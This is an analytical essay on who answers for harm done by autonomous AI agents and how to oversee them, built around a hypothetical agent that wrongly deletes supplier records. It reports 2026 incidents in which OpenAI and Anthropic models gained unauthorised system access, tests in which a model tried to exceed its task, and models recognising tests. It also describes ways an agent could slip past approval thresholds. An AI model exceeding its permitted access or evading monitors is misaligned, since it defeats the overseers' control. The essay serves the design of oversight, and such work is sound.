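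*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nearly reverses the view that the customer answers for the result. It centers responsibility on the agent, which stands in for the intent of its author or designer. It reasons that whoever receives something from another party is responsible for accepting it, and the agent accepts the language model's recommendations and activates the tools. This makes the software firm the first party responsible. But the distributor accepted the agent from the software firm, so the same principle seems to make the distributor responsible too.

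### Dividing accountability by control

A defender of the customer's choice can concede most of this and still hold that people should answer for what they control. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act on someone's behalf, suggests placing responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control each risk. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware applies a similar rule inside the customer's organisation. She told ITPro that an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one case is responsible only for the decision they can actually make.

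For the overnight agent, the division might look like this.

| Choice | Who controlled it | What they should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting without a pause | The software firm, unless the distributor changed the default | Why the product removes records outright when some matches will be wrong |
| How the agent recognises duplicates | The software firm, perhaps with the developer of the underlying model | How often it makes mistakes, and whether the distributor knew |
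| Permission to delete | The administrator | Why a new agent inherited an old script's access |
| The goal and the deadline | The manager | Why the instructions did not mention branches that share a name |
| Running at night without an alert | The distributor's management, or the software firm if the product had no alerts | Who they expected to be watching |
| Use of the stop button | The engineer, in name only | Very little, since she did not know there was anything to stop |

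The table makes it much harder to blame the engineer, but it doesn't settle how to share the cost. *Delegation Rights* would hold the account holder responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings, and the agent's provider responsible for acting outside the scope of its authority. Neither happened here, because no warning appeared and the agent had permission to delete. The scheme also makes the provider responsible for "unsafe automation under its control", which probably covers an agent that permanently deletes records because of a similar name. The software firm could have foreseen that some customers would deal with several branches of one company, but it would reasonably reply that the distributor was better placed to know which ones.

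The supplier shouldn't have to wait while the distributor and the software firm argue. It dealt with the distributor, so the distributor should explain the loss and put it right, then recover part of the cost from the software firm. Under terms like Anthropic's commercial ones, however, the distributor would recover little. The supplier's complaint has nothing to do with intellectual property, and the terms exclude liability for lost data and cap anything that remains at a year's fees. Mayer Brown suggests that a customer might get past such a cap by alleging gross negligence, but that is hard to prove when the product did what its permissions allowed. Unless the contract divides liability according to who controlled what, the distributor will pay for the software firm's choices as well as its own.

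## The view that a person must approve consequential actions

Deciding who pays for the forty lost supplier records doesn't restore them, so some builders would make the agent wait for a person's approval before it does anything consequential. They can defend this on practical grounds, because a person may catch an error before it becomes irreversible, and on moral grounds, because a decision that affects people should belong to someone who can give reasons for it.

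Builders who require a person's approval should know what role they want that person to play. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated system, and complain that lawmakers rarely say which they want. The roles include correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking the blame and slowing the system down. Several of these have nothing to do with accuracy, so a reviewer could do well at one role and fail at another.

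### Catching an error in time

The practical argument for approval requires only that the reviewer catch some of the agent's errors, even if she is no better than the agent overall. For example, a clerk in the distributor's accounts department who knows that two branches trade under one name would refuse a deletion that looked reasonable from the data. If she didn't see it until nine in the morning, after the agent had acted, the record would already be gone.

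Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that could accuse people of fraud without human review. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that the people it flagged often did not check, charged them with fraud if they did not reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

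This was not a controlled comparison, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have been different from the start. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that review helped. Even with review, the agency was wrong in nearly half of the accusations its staff had checked, which is a good reason to repair the system before adding a reviewer. The practical argument for review would fail if reviewers caught almost no errors, and whether they do is an empirical question.

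### Owing someone a reason

That result weakens the moral argument less. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) asks what people would lose if AI replaced judges, even if its rulings were legally correct. They would lose explanations that justify a ruling as well as describe its cause. He gives the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture, which might usually have given the right answer, but for a bad reason. People would also lose answerability, since a judge commits herself to a decision and can take responsibility for it. Finally, they would lose reciprocity, because the judge and the person before her reason from the same law, and she can respond to his arguments.

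The moral argument can hold even if reviewers catch few errors, because the person affected still has someone who considered the case and can explain the outcome. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know a human might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas thinks they have noticed something of real value.

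Answerability has to be weighed against other values, though. Tasioulas discusses a study of the American asylum system, in which officials assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. An applicant who drew the first judge might prefer a consistent decision to an answerable one. Tasioulas accepts that better outcomes could sometimes outweigh answerability, but does not say how much better they would have to be.

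A defender of automation can also reply that people already answer for the system, because they designed it and chose to use it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* holds that if a computer made an original decision, there would be nobody to hold responsible, since computers cannot grasp moral reasons. That seems too strong for the distributor, where the software firm, the administrator and the manager all have choices to explain. Tasioulas claims, more carefully, that the designers answer in a diffuse way to everyone the system affects, whereas a judge answers directly to the person whose case she decided.

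He writes about courts, and his argument applies more strongly to some agent actions than to others. A field worker who loses a job because of a scheduling agent's recommendations has a strong claim to hear reasons from a person. Nobody has a similar claim over a genuine duplicate in a supplier database, so the case for requiring approval of most of the maintenance agent's work is practical.

Suppose the clerk clicks "approve all" without reading the list, and a supplier calls the next day to ask why its account is gone. She could check the record and answer that the names matched, but that reason played no part in her decision. Tasioulas calls a justification "fool's gold" when someone produces it afterwards and it had no effect on the outcome. He was writing about explanations from AI systems, but the description also fits the clerk's answer. She can answer for approving without reading,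 and her manager can answer for handing her 300 items at the end of the day. But nobody can answer for the decision about that supplier, because nobody made one. At this point the moral argument mostly fails, and the gate mainly adds a delay and identifies someone to blame.

European data protection law raises a similar problem. Tasioulas, in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, describes Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation as a qualified right to a human decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies human involvement by its causal role, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A lender therefore can't assume that having an employee act on the score makes the decision a human one.

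### How an approval gate works

If only an instruction to ask first prevents an agent from running a delete command, human approval depends on the agent following that instruction. A more reliable design gives the database password to a separate program instead of the agent. The agent sends each proposed action to that program, which either runs it or holds it for a reviewer.

The program needs rules about which actions to hold for approval. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat of the technology company Cognizant says that people must sign off on transactions the company's agents initiate, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics. In some processes, the company instead has one agent monitor another and call in a person when a transaction looks out of scope. Fixed rules are predictable but miss cases that nobody foresaw. A monitoring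 agent may catch some of those, though it may also miss the same things as the first agent. Either way, the need for approval should depend on an action's effect, not the command's name. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval to delete a record could blank out every field instead, and one that needs approval for more than fifty deletions could make 300 in batches of forty.

A request that reads only "Delete 300 duplicates?" gives the reviewer too little information to judge it. A useful request would show each pair of supplier records side by side, highlight the fields that differ, and list recent orders, unpaid invoices and whether anyone could undo the deletion. The program should take these facts from the database, because the agent's summary would repeat any mistakes the agent had made.

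If she refuses, the record stays. The agent should receive her reason and should not try to get the same result another way. She should also be able to refuse one item without rejecting the other 299.

The reviewer may not reply at all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* proposes a test for this case, which is to ask what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes. If the system approves a request automatically after an hour, it still produces a decision, so the arrangement is monitored autonomy even with an "approve" button. When a person must approve the change, the duplicates stay in place until someone does, so an unanswered request should go to a second reviewer before the month-end payments are due.

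The program should record the exact action, the information on the reviewer's screen, her answer, how long she had the request open and what happened next. Her approval should cover only the listed records as they stood when she saw them. Investigators can then see what the reviewer decided, whereas under monitored autonomy a log with no veto doesn't show whether the supervisor agreed or wasn't watching.

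### Which of the overnight agent's actions need a gate

| Action | Severity if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Who is affected | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare names and addresses | None | Nothing to undo | Nobody | No |
| Mark a record as a possible duplicate | Low | Yes, at once | Accounts staff | No |
| Hide a record for thirty days | Moderate, because orders may fail | Yes, once someone notices | The supplier and the buyers | Only if the supplier has open orders or unpaid invoices |
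| Merge two records | High, because payment histories mix | With difficulty | Both suppliers | Yes |
| Delete a record permanently | High | Only from a backup | The supplier | Yes |

Whether an action in this table needs approval depends largely on whether it can be reversed, but a reversible action can still do lasting harm. Staff can restore a hidden record in seconds, but they can't restore the morning's orders that failed while it was missing, so hiding a record needs approval when the supplier has business in progress. Even actions that don't need approval should have a nightly limit, because although one wrong mark is trivial, several thousand would make the marks useless.

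### What reviewing costs

The time needed for approvals depends mainly on how many requests arrive and how long the reviewer spends on each. For example, 150 requests a day would take 75 minutes at 30 seconds each, or 12.5 minutes at five seconds each. If the requests were spread over an eight-hour day, one would arrive about every three minutes, and the reviewer would lose more time to interruptions unless the program grouped the requests. Five seconds is enough to read two company names, but probably not to compare two addresses and check for unpaid invoices.

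At the same rates, reading the distributor's 300 deletions, forty of them wrong, would take 150 minutes carefully or 25 minutes hurriedly. Suppose, again for illustration, that the careful reader catches twenty of the mistakes and the hurried one catches four. The hurried reader lets 36 wrong deletions through instead of twenty, though she spends slightly less time per mistake caught, about six minutes rather than seven and a half. The extra 125 minutes of careful reading catch sixteen more mistakes at roughly eight minutes each, which is surely less time than it would take to restore a supplier's account and its failed orders.

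Sending fewer approval requests would save more time than reading them faster. If 220 of the 300 pairs matched in every field and had no open orders or invoices, the agent could hide one record from each of those pairs without asking and request approval for only the other 80. At 30 seconds each, those would take 40 minutes. The builder would then have to answer for the rule that determines which pairs are safe to handle without approval.

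### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has put a weaker version of this view into law. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields. The article probably covers an agent that influences bonuses and dismissals, but not one that tidies a parts distributor's supplier database.

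Providers, the Act's term for those who develop such systems and put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

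- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

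Nothing on this list requires an approval gate. A supervisor with a veto, a stop button and enough information to use them could meet its requirements, so Article 14 generally permits monitored autonomy. The distributor's engineer, who received no alert, would still not meet them. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

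The provider must build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. *Article 26* sets out the duties of customers, whom the Act calls deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If a system in one of the listed fields makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people it is being used.

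*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider must enable the overseer to stay aware of the bias. Awareness seems a weak remedy, since a clerk with ten minutes to review 300 items may know that she is relying on the agent too much and have no way to stop.

Neither article's duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start date for high-risk systems in the listed fields from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August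 2030 regardless.

### What the view asks of a builder

A builder who relies on approval needs a reviewer who has time, knowledge and the authority to refuse. The software firm could use a trial run to estimate how many hours of review the agent needs, then tell customers, as it would with storage requirements.

Whether the approver knows enough to judge a request depends on who receives it. The on-call engineer understands servers, but the accounts clerk knows which suppliers have branches. Like anyone who mostly watches a machine, she may lose that knowledge over time. The industry analyst Fern Halper also raised this risk with TechTarget. Finding an occasional batch of duplicates by hand might help the clerk keep her knowledge.

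Dan Leiva, who runs the advisory firm CXAmplify, told TechTarget that reviewers must be able to say that something is wrong without being penalized, or nobody will do so. If the clerk's manager judges her by how quickly she finishes the month-end cleanup, every refusal counts against her. The software firm doesn't set her targets, but it can make refusing as easy as approving, warn the manager when approvals arrive faster than anyone could read, and keep deletion switched off until the customer names a reviewer. If the customer has nobody available to review deletions, the firm can still sell it an agent that only marks duplicates.

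## The view that agents may act alone within limits

A database of 5,000 suppliers contains about 12.5 million possible pairs, and the maintenance agent has to rule out nearly all of them to find the 300 duplicates. No clerk will check more than a tiny fraction of that work. Builders who favour limits accept this and instead restrict what the agent can reach, make its actions reversible, keep logs, and make sure that someone or something can stop it.

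An agent whose database account lacks permission to delete can't delete records, even when nobody is awake to review its work. The limit holds on the three-hundredth attempt as reliably as on the first, while a reviewer's attention is much less dependable. Approval lowers the chance that a mistake gets through, whereas limits mostly reduce the damage when one does. If staff can restore a supplier's record in seconds, and nobody has ordered from that supplier in the meantime, it makes little sense to spend thirty seconds checking every record beforehand.

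A person who approves each step can also miss the harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works alone for hours or days, and warns that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result nobody would have approved. The maintenance agent might move a supplier's unpaid invoices to a similar record on Monday, mark the empty record as inactive on Tuesday, and remove inactive records on Friday. A clerk could reasonably approve all three steps without realizing that together they merged two companies' records. A rule against removing any supplier with an order in the past year would have stopped the last step, regardless of the earlier ones.

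### Restricting what the agent can reach

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of agents already in use, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines limits with approval. By default it can only read, and it needs the user's consent to edit a file or run a command. The user can also define a "sandbox", an enclosed area where the agent works without asking. It can write only to the folder where the user started it and to that folder's subfolders.

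The distributor could do something similar with an account that can read and hide supplier records but can't delete them. The database could stop the account from hiding suppliers with open orders or unpaid invoices, and could accept no more than fifty changes a night. The administrator would have had to write new permissions instead of copying the old script's, which might have taken an hour, but no record would have been permanently lost.

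With a cap of fifty, the agent could still have wrongly hidden six or seven suppliers at its rate of forty mistakes in 300. A cap limits how many mistakes an agent can make in a night, but it doesn't make the agent better at recognising duplicates. The other rules cover only the cases the administrator thought of. She might exclude suppliers with open orders and forget the one whose quarterly order is due on Thursday. If she tightens the rules to cover every such case, the agent will clear fewer duplicates, and builders complain that such controls make agents less useful.

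### Making mistakes reversible

If the agent hides duplicates for thirty days before removing them, staff have a month to notice a mistake. They also need to be able to restore single records, because restoring the whole database to its state at one in the morning would bring back the missing suppliers but erase every order staff had entered since.

Thirty days is long enough to notice that an account is missing if the supplier trades every week, but not if it trades twice a year. That account could be hidden in March and gone by May without anyone looking for it. An undo also has no effect outside the database. If the agent has emailed a supplier to say that its account is closed, the distributor can apologise but can't take the message back.

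### Reading the log and stopping the work

A log can replace some of the work of approval if somebody reads it. Suppose the clerk arrives at eight and checks a random twenty of the night's 300 changes. At thirty seconds each, this takes ten minutes, while reading all 300 would take two and a half hours. With forty mistakes among the 300, there is about a 95 per cent chance that her sample includes at least one. If she recognises it, she can undo the whole batch before most orders go out. This is probably the best practical argument for limits, but it holds only if the changes can be reversed, because the agent has already made them by the time she checks.

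Sampling also often misses rare mistakes. If only three of the 300 changes were wrong, her sample would miss all three about 80% of the time.

The on-call engineer needs an alert as well as a stop button. An automatic monitor could pause the job when the agent changes far more records than usual, and then wake her. The job should stay paused until she answers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a slower arrangement for the company's own research. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within thirty minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another thirty minutes that the alarm is false. The distributor can't wait that long to pause a job, because an agent could delete 300 records in less than a minute.

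Stopping an agent partway can also leave records inconsistent, for example if it has moved a supplier's invoices but hasn't yet hidden the duplicate record. A builder can avoid this by grouping the changes to each pair of records into one transaction, which the database either completes or cancels.

It is harder to establish whether a monitor detects the right things. OpenAI tested a new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. OpenAI says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that it judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. The result is encouraging, but the company had designed the safeguards in response to those same failures. At the distributor, a monitor that counts changes would catch 300 deletions in one night but miss a single wrong deletion on a quiet night.

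When an agent makes a mistake within its limits, the person who set those limits has to explain and answer for it, rather than a reviewer, provided the distributor has kept a record of who that person was. She could tell a supplier that the agent hides any record whose name and address nearly match another's. That would be the real reason, which the clerk who clicked "approve all" could not give. But she would be citing a general rule, and the supplier would still be right to complain that nobody had considered its case.

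### Earning more autonomy

The limits on an agent can change over time. In May 2026 researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and the guidance on agents that followed includes a principle of human oversight. The principle is that people can't approve every action in a long chain, so they should make decisions at set points, which depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. A customer can combine approval gates with live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. Once an agent has proved reliable, the customer can relax the approvals and give it more autonomy.

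For the first three months, the maintenance agent might only mark possible duplicates for a clerk to check. If the clerk finds few mistakes, the agent could start hiding records that match in every field, and later those that nearly match. Permanent deletion could always require approval. The distributor would also need a rule for taking autonomy away, which is easy to forget when everything is going well.

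*HERA* (2026), a paper on an agent that takes measurements on quantum devices in a laboratory, includes such a rule. In one mode, the agent writes each measurement and a human operator runs it. In the other, the agent runs the measurements itself, but only after the operator has completed the safety set-up and granted autonomy with an agreed phrase. The agent never changes a safety limit. If it has any concern about the equipment, it stops, notifies the operator and returns to the first mode until the operator grants autonomy again. In one case, it resumed after the operator ruled that a leakage was acceptable. The weakness is that the agent must notice the problem. The maintenance agent had no concern about the forty branches, so it wouldn't have stopped under this rule.

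The customer also has to decide what counts as good performance. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in with its user. In one test, the agent checked in less often with a simulated user who had approved 95 per cent of requests, and it stopped pausing for approval of low-risk plans. It still had to pause when there were certain warning signs, such as changes to security-sensitive files. This should spare a careful user many pointless questions. But an approval rate records what the user did, so it measures only indirectly whether the agent was right. A user who approved everything without reading it would have a rate of 100 per cent, and a system that relied on that rate would give the most freedom to the agent with the least supervision.

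### What a clean record proves

Suppose the distributor uses a better measure, and staff check the results of 300 runs and find no harmful actions. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of causing harm, the chance that all 300 are harmless is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. An agent with a higher rate of harm would produce such a record less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm. For any long record without harm, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound, which here is 3/300, or 1 per cent.

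The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But a customer who wants to rely on the record has to plan for the rates the record can't rule out. These rates matter more as the agent does more work. The last column below assumes 1,000 runs a week, with one harmful action in each harmful run.

| Clean runs so far | 95% upper bound on harm per run | Harmful actions a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 100 |
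| 300 | About 1% | About 10 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1 every ten weeks |

A software firm with many customers could collect 3,000 runs in three weeks. The distributor runs its agent once a night, so it would need about ten months to reach 300 runs, and the bound would still allow three or four bad nights a year. If it ran the agent only before the month-end payments, 300 runs would take 25 years.

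These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that staff notice every harm. If staff notice only half of the harmful runs, 300 apparently clean runs are compatible with a rate of 2 per cent, or twenty harmful actions a week. The runs may not be independent either. They might come from thirty customers, with ten runs each. If the outcome depends almost entirely on how a customer names its suppliers, the firm has in effect tested only thirty cases, and the bound is closer to 10 per cent. The calculation also leaves out severity. A run that hides one dormant supplier counts the same as one that deletes the largest supplier.

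A new model may be more or less likely to cause harm than the old one, so the old model's record can't be used to set a limit on the new model's risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an extreme example. The company gave two of its models very hard tasks in a simulated environment, without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, to see whether they would go outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and the newer Astra never did. A customer who switched from Astra to Sol and relied on Astra's record would have badly underestimated the risk. Astra's result is also hard to interpret without the number of tests. No attempts in 30 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, and none in 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1 per cent.

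OpenAI later cautioned, in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing and safeguards, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of the monitoring and evidence that the model may recognise when it is being tested. If a model behaves differently under test, even a very long test record would be a poor guide to its ordinary work.

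Giving an agent a new tool makes new kinds of harm possible. If the distributor connects the maintenance agent to its payments system, 300 nights without an error in the supplier database don't show whether the agent will pay the wrong invoice. A new task can also make new kinds of harm possible, even if the software doesn't change. If an agent has only worked for firms with one address per supplier, its record doesn't show whether it will confuse two branches of the same supplier.

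Part of the record may still be useful after such a change. For example, if the new version makes the same choices as the old one on several thousand past cases, the customer has some reason to trust it with similar ones. But the customer would have to run that comparison before relying on the old record, and keep the new tool or task behind a gate until it had its own record.

### How people supervise agents in use

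The largest published evidence on whether people relax approval as they gain experience comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026. It covered interactive sessions of Claude Code, which the company could follow from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that other organisations had built on its models. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it.

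People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

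That inference is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users may not have found the setting yet. People who disliked the agent's work presumably stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users. Someone who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing, and so has less need to interrupt it. The higher interruption rate may therefore mean that people are making the same corrections at a different point. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks.

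Users may also interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to carry on alone. The agent also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

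The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then shortened somewhat. Short turns are easy to watch, but few people will watch an agent for 45 minutes, and the overnight agent is one of these long cases.

The sample of tool calls looks more reassuring. Claude classified 80 per cent of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73 per cent as having some human involvement. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample. The share with human involvement fell from 87 per cent on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. The true figures for human involvement are probably lower, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified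 it where there was none.

None of this shows whether the sessions without approval went worse. To find out, Anthropic would need to know what happened afterwards, such as whether the code failed a month later or a customer lost data, and a developer's usage data seldom extends that far. Anthropic's staff also couldn't link separate tool calls into a single job, tell real work from a test, or see reviews that customers carried out in their own systems. A sample of single calls wouldn't show a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps, like the merger of two suppliers.

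The data also covers customers and supervisors, but includes almost nothing about what the people who build agents think. Software made up nearly half of the tool calls and nearly all of the Claude Code sessions, and it is unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but a bigger sample of the same product doesn't solve that problem. The company also earns more when people let agents do more, which is a good reason for outside researchers to study the outcomes, though it doesn't make the company's figures wrong.

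### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have more experience of limiting agents than almost anyone, and in 2026 agents at both companies acted outside their limits. OpenAI had given some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and monitored its use. When the model behaved in ways the company's tests had missed, OpenAI withdrew access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that tracked whole sessions and could pause the work. By July it had restored limited access, and it said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

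That month, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every test and training run in which a model could use tools. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

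OpenAI first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the runs one by one. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September. The company now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

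In the three incidents where Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, the company had also deliberately switched off their usual cybersecurity safeguards for testing, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models were in an outside company's test environment and had internet access by mistake. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model took unauthorised actions after the testers had given it internet access on purpose. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company then decided to resume testing, with new rules for outside testers and changes to containment and monitoring. It moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and said it planned an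 independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Both companies responded mainly by tightening the limits rather than requiring a person to approve every action, which suggests that they regard approval of each step as impractical for this kind of work. However, when OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding product Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. For customers who connect to the model directly, the task simply stops. OpenAI admits that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

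In September, despite the tighter limits, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement, in which models train and take tests offline while the company uses its strongest models to look for ways out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that these agents found previously unknown flaws, that OpenAI fixed them, and that training resumed on 1 October.

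Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

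## The view that some autonomy should not be built

Few builders can spend as much on monitoring as OpenAI, and even OpenAI's system had weaknesses. A builder who doubts that limits will hold may conclude that some agents shouldn't be built. The ethics-centric builders whom Roberts and Zarrin quote wanted higher standards for agents, but didn't conclude that some shouldn't be built.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against full autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. All four worked at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. The paper ranks agents on five levels by how much of a program the AI model controls. The last column below applies those levels to the distributor's database.

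| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | The database job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | The program prints the model's opinion on whether two records match |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works | The model sends each pair to a "duplicate" list or a "keep" list |
| Tool call | How a function runs | What the functions do | The model chooses which records to pass to a comparison tool |
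| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The agent compares and deletes until it judges the job finished |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Nothing | The agent writes its own program to clean the database and runs it |

They argue that risk to people rises as people give up control. They based this on claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the claims under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and asked what would happen to each value as the model controlled more. More autonomy can bring both benefits and harms. For example, a more autonomous agent can finish more of a user's work, but it can also replace an employee. For safety, security and privacy, they judge that more autonomy only increases the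 risk.

Their security argument best explains why they draw the line at the fifth level. At the first four, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the fifth, the agent can write new code, which may give it a way to reach outsiders that the developers never considered.

Mitchell and colleagues based these judgements on reasoning, not on counts of incidents at each level. Their general claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible, but it has exceptions. A router that decides which emergency calls reach an ambulance crew could cause deaths, while an agent that writes code on an isolated computer with no important files could do very little harm. They also say that full autonomy has no clear benefit, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that agents become more helpful at each level. They probably mean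 that semi-autonomous agents provide most of the benefit with less risk. That may be true, but they would have to compare the fourth and fifth levels directly to show it.

Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before staff compared separate warning systems and found the error. The staff had an independent source to check, which a clerk with a list of 300 names may not have. The example is persuasive for systems that could start a nuclear war by mistake, but much less so for a system that could lose a distributor some orders.

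### Where the line falls

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent in their introduction as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but in their table of levels as any model that creates and runs new code. Claude Code is fully autonomous by the table's definition, even when its user approves every command, but not by the introduction's definition if it stays inside its sandbox.

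The introduction's definition is easier to defend because it doesn't rule out an ordinary programming tool. It also brings the paper's position close to the view that agents may act alone within limits. The remaining disagreement is mainly about agents whose limits nobody can guarantee. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) draws the line elsewhere, at systems that develop their own objectives.

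None of these definitions covers the overnight agent, assuming it used only functions the software firm had written. The manager set its goal, and it was a multi-step agent, one level below fully autonomous. It still deleted forty live records while its supervisor slept. A builder could therefore refuse to build fully autonomous agents and still sell this one. However, Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable ways to override semi-autonomous agents, and a stop button without an alert is hardly a reliable override.

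### What defenders of autonomy reply

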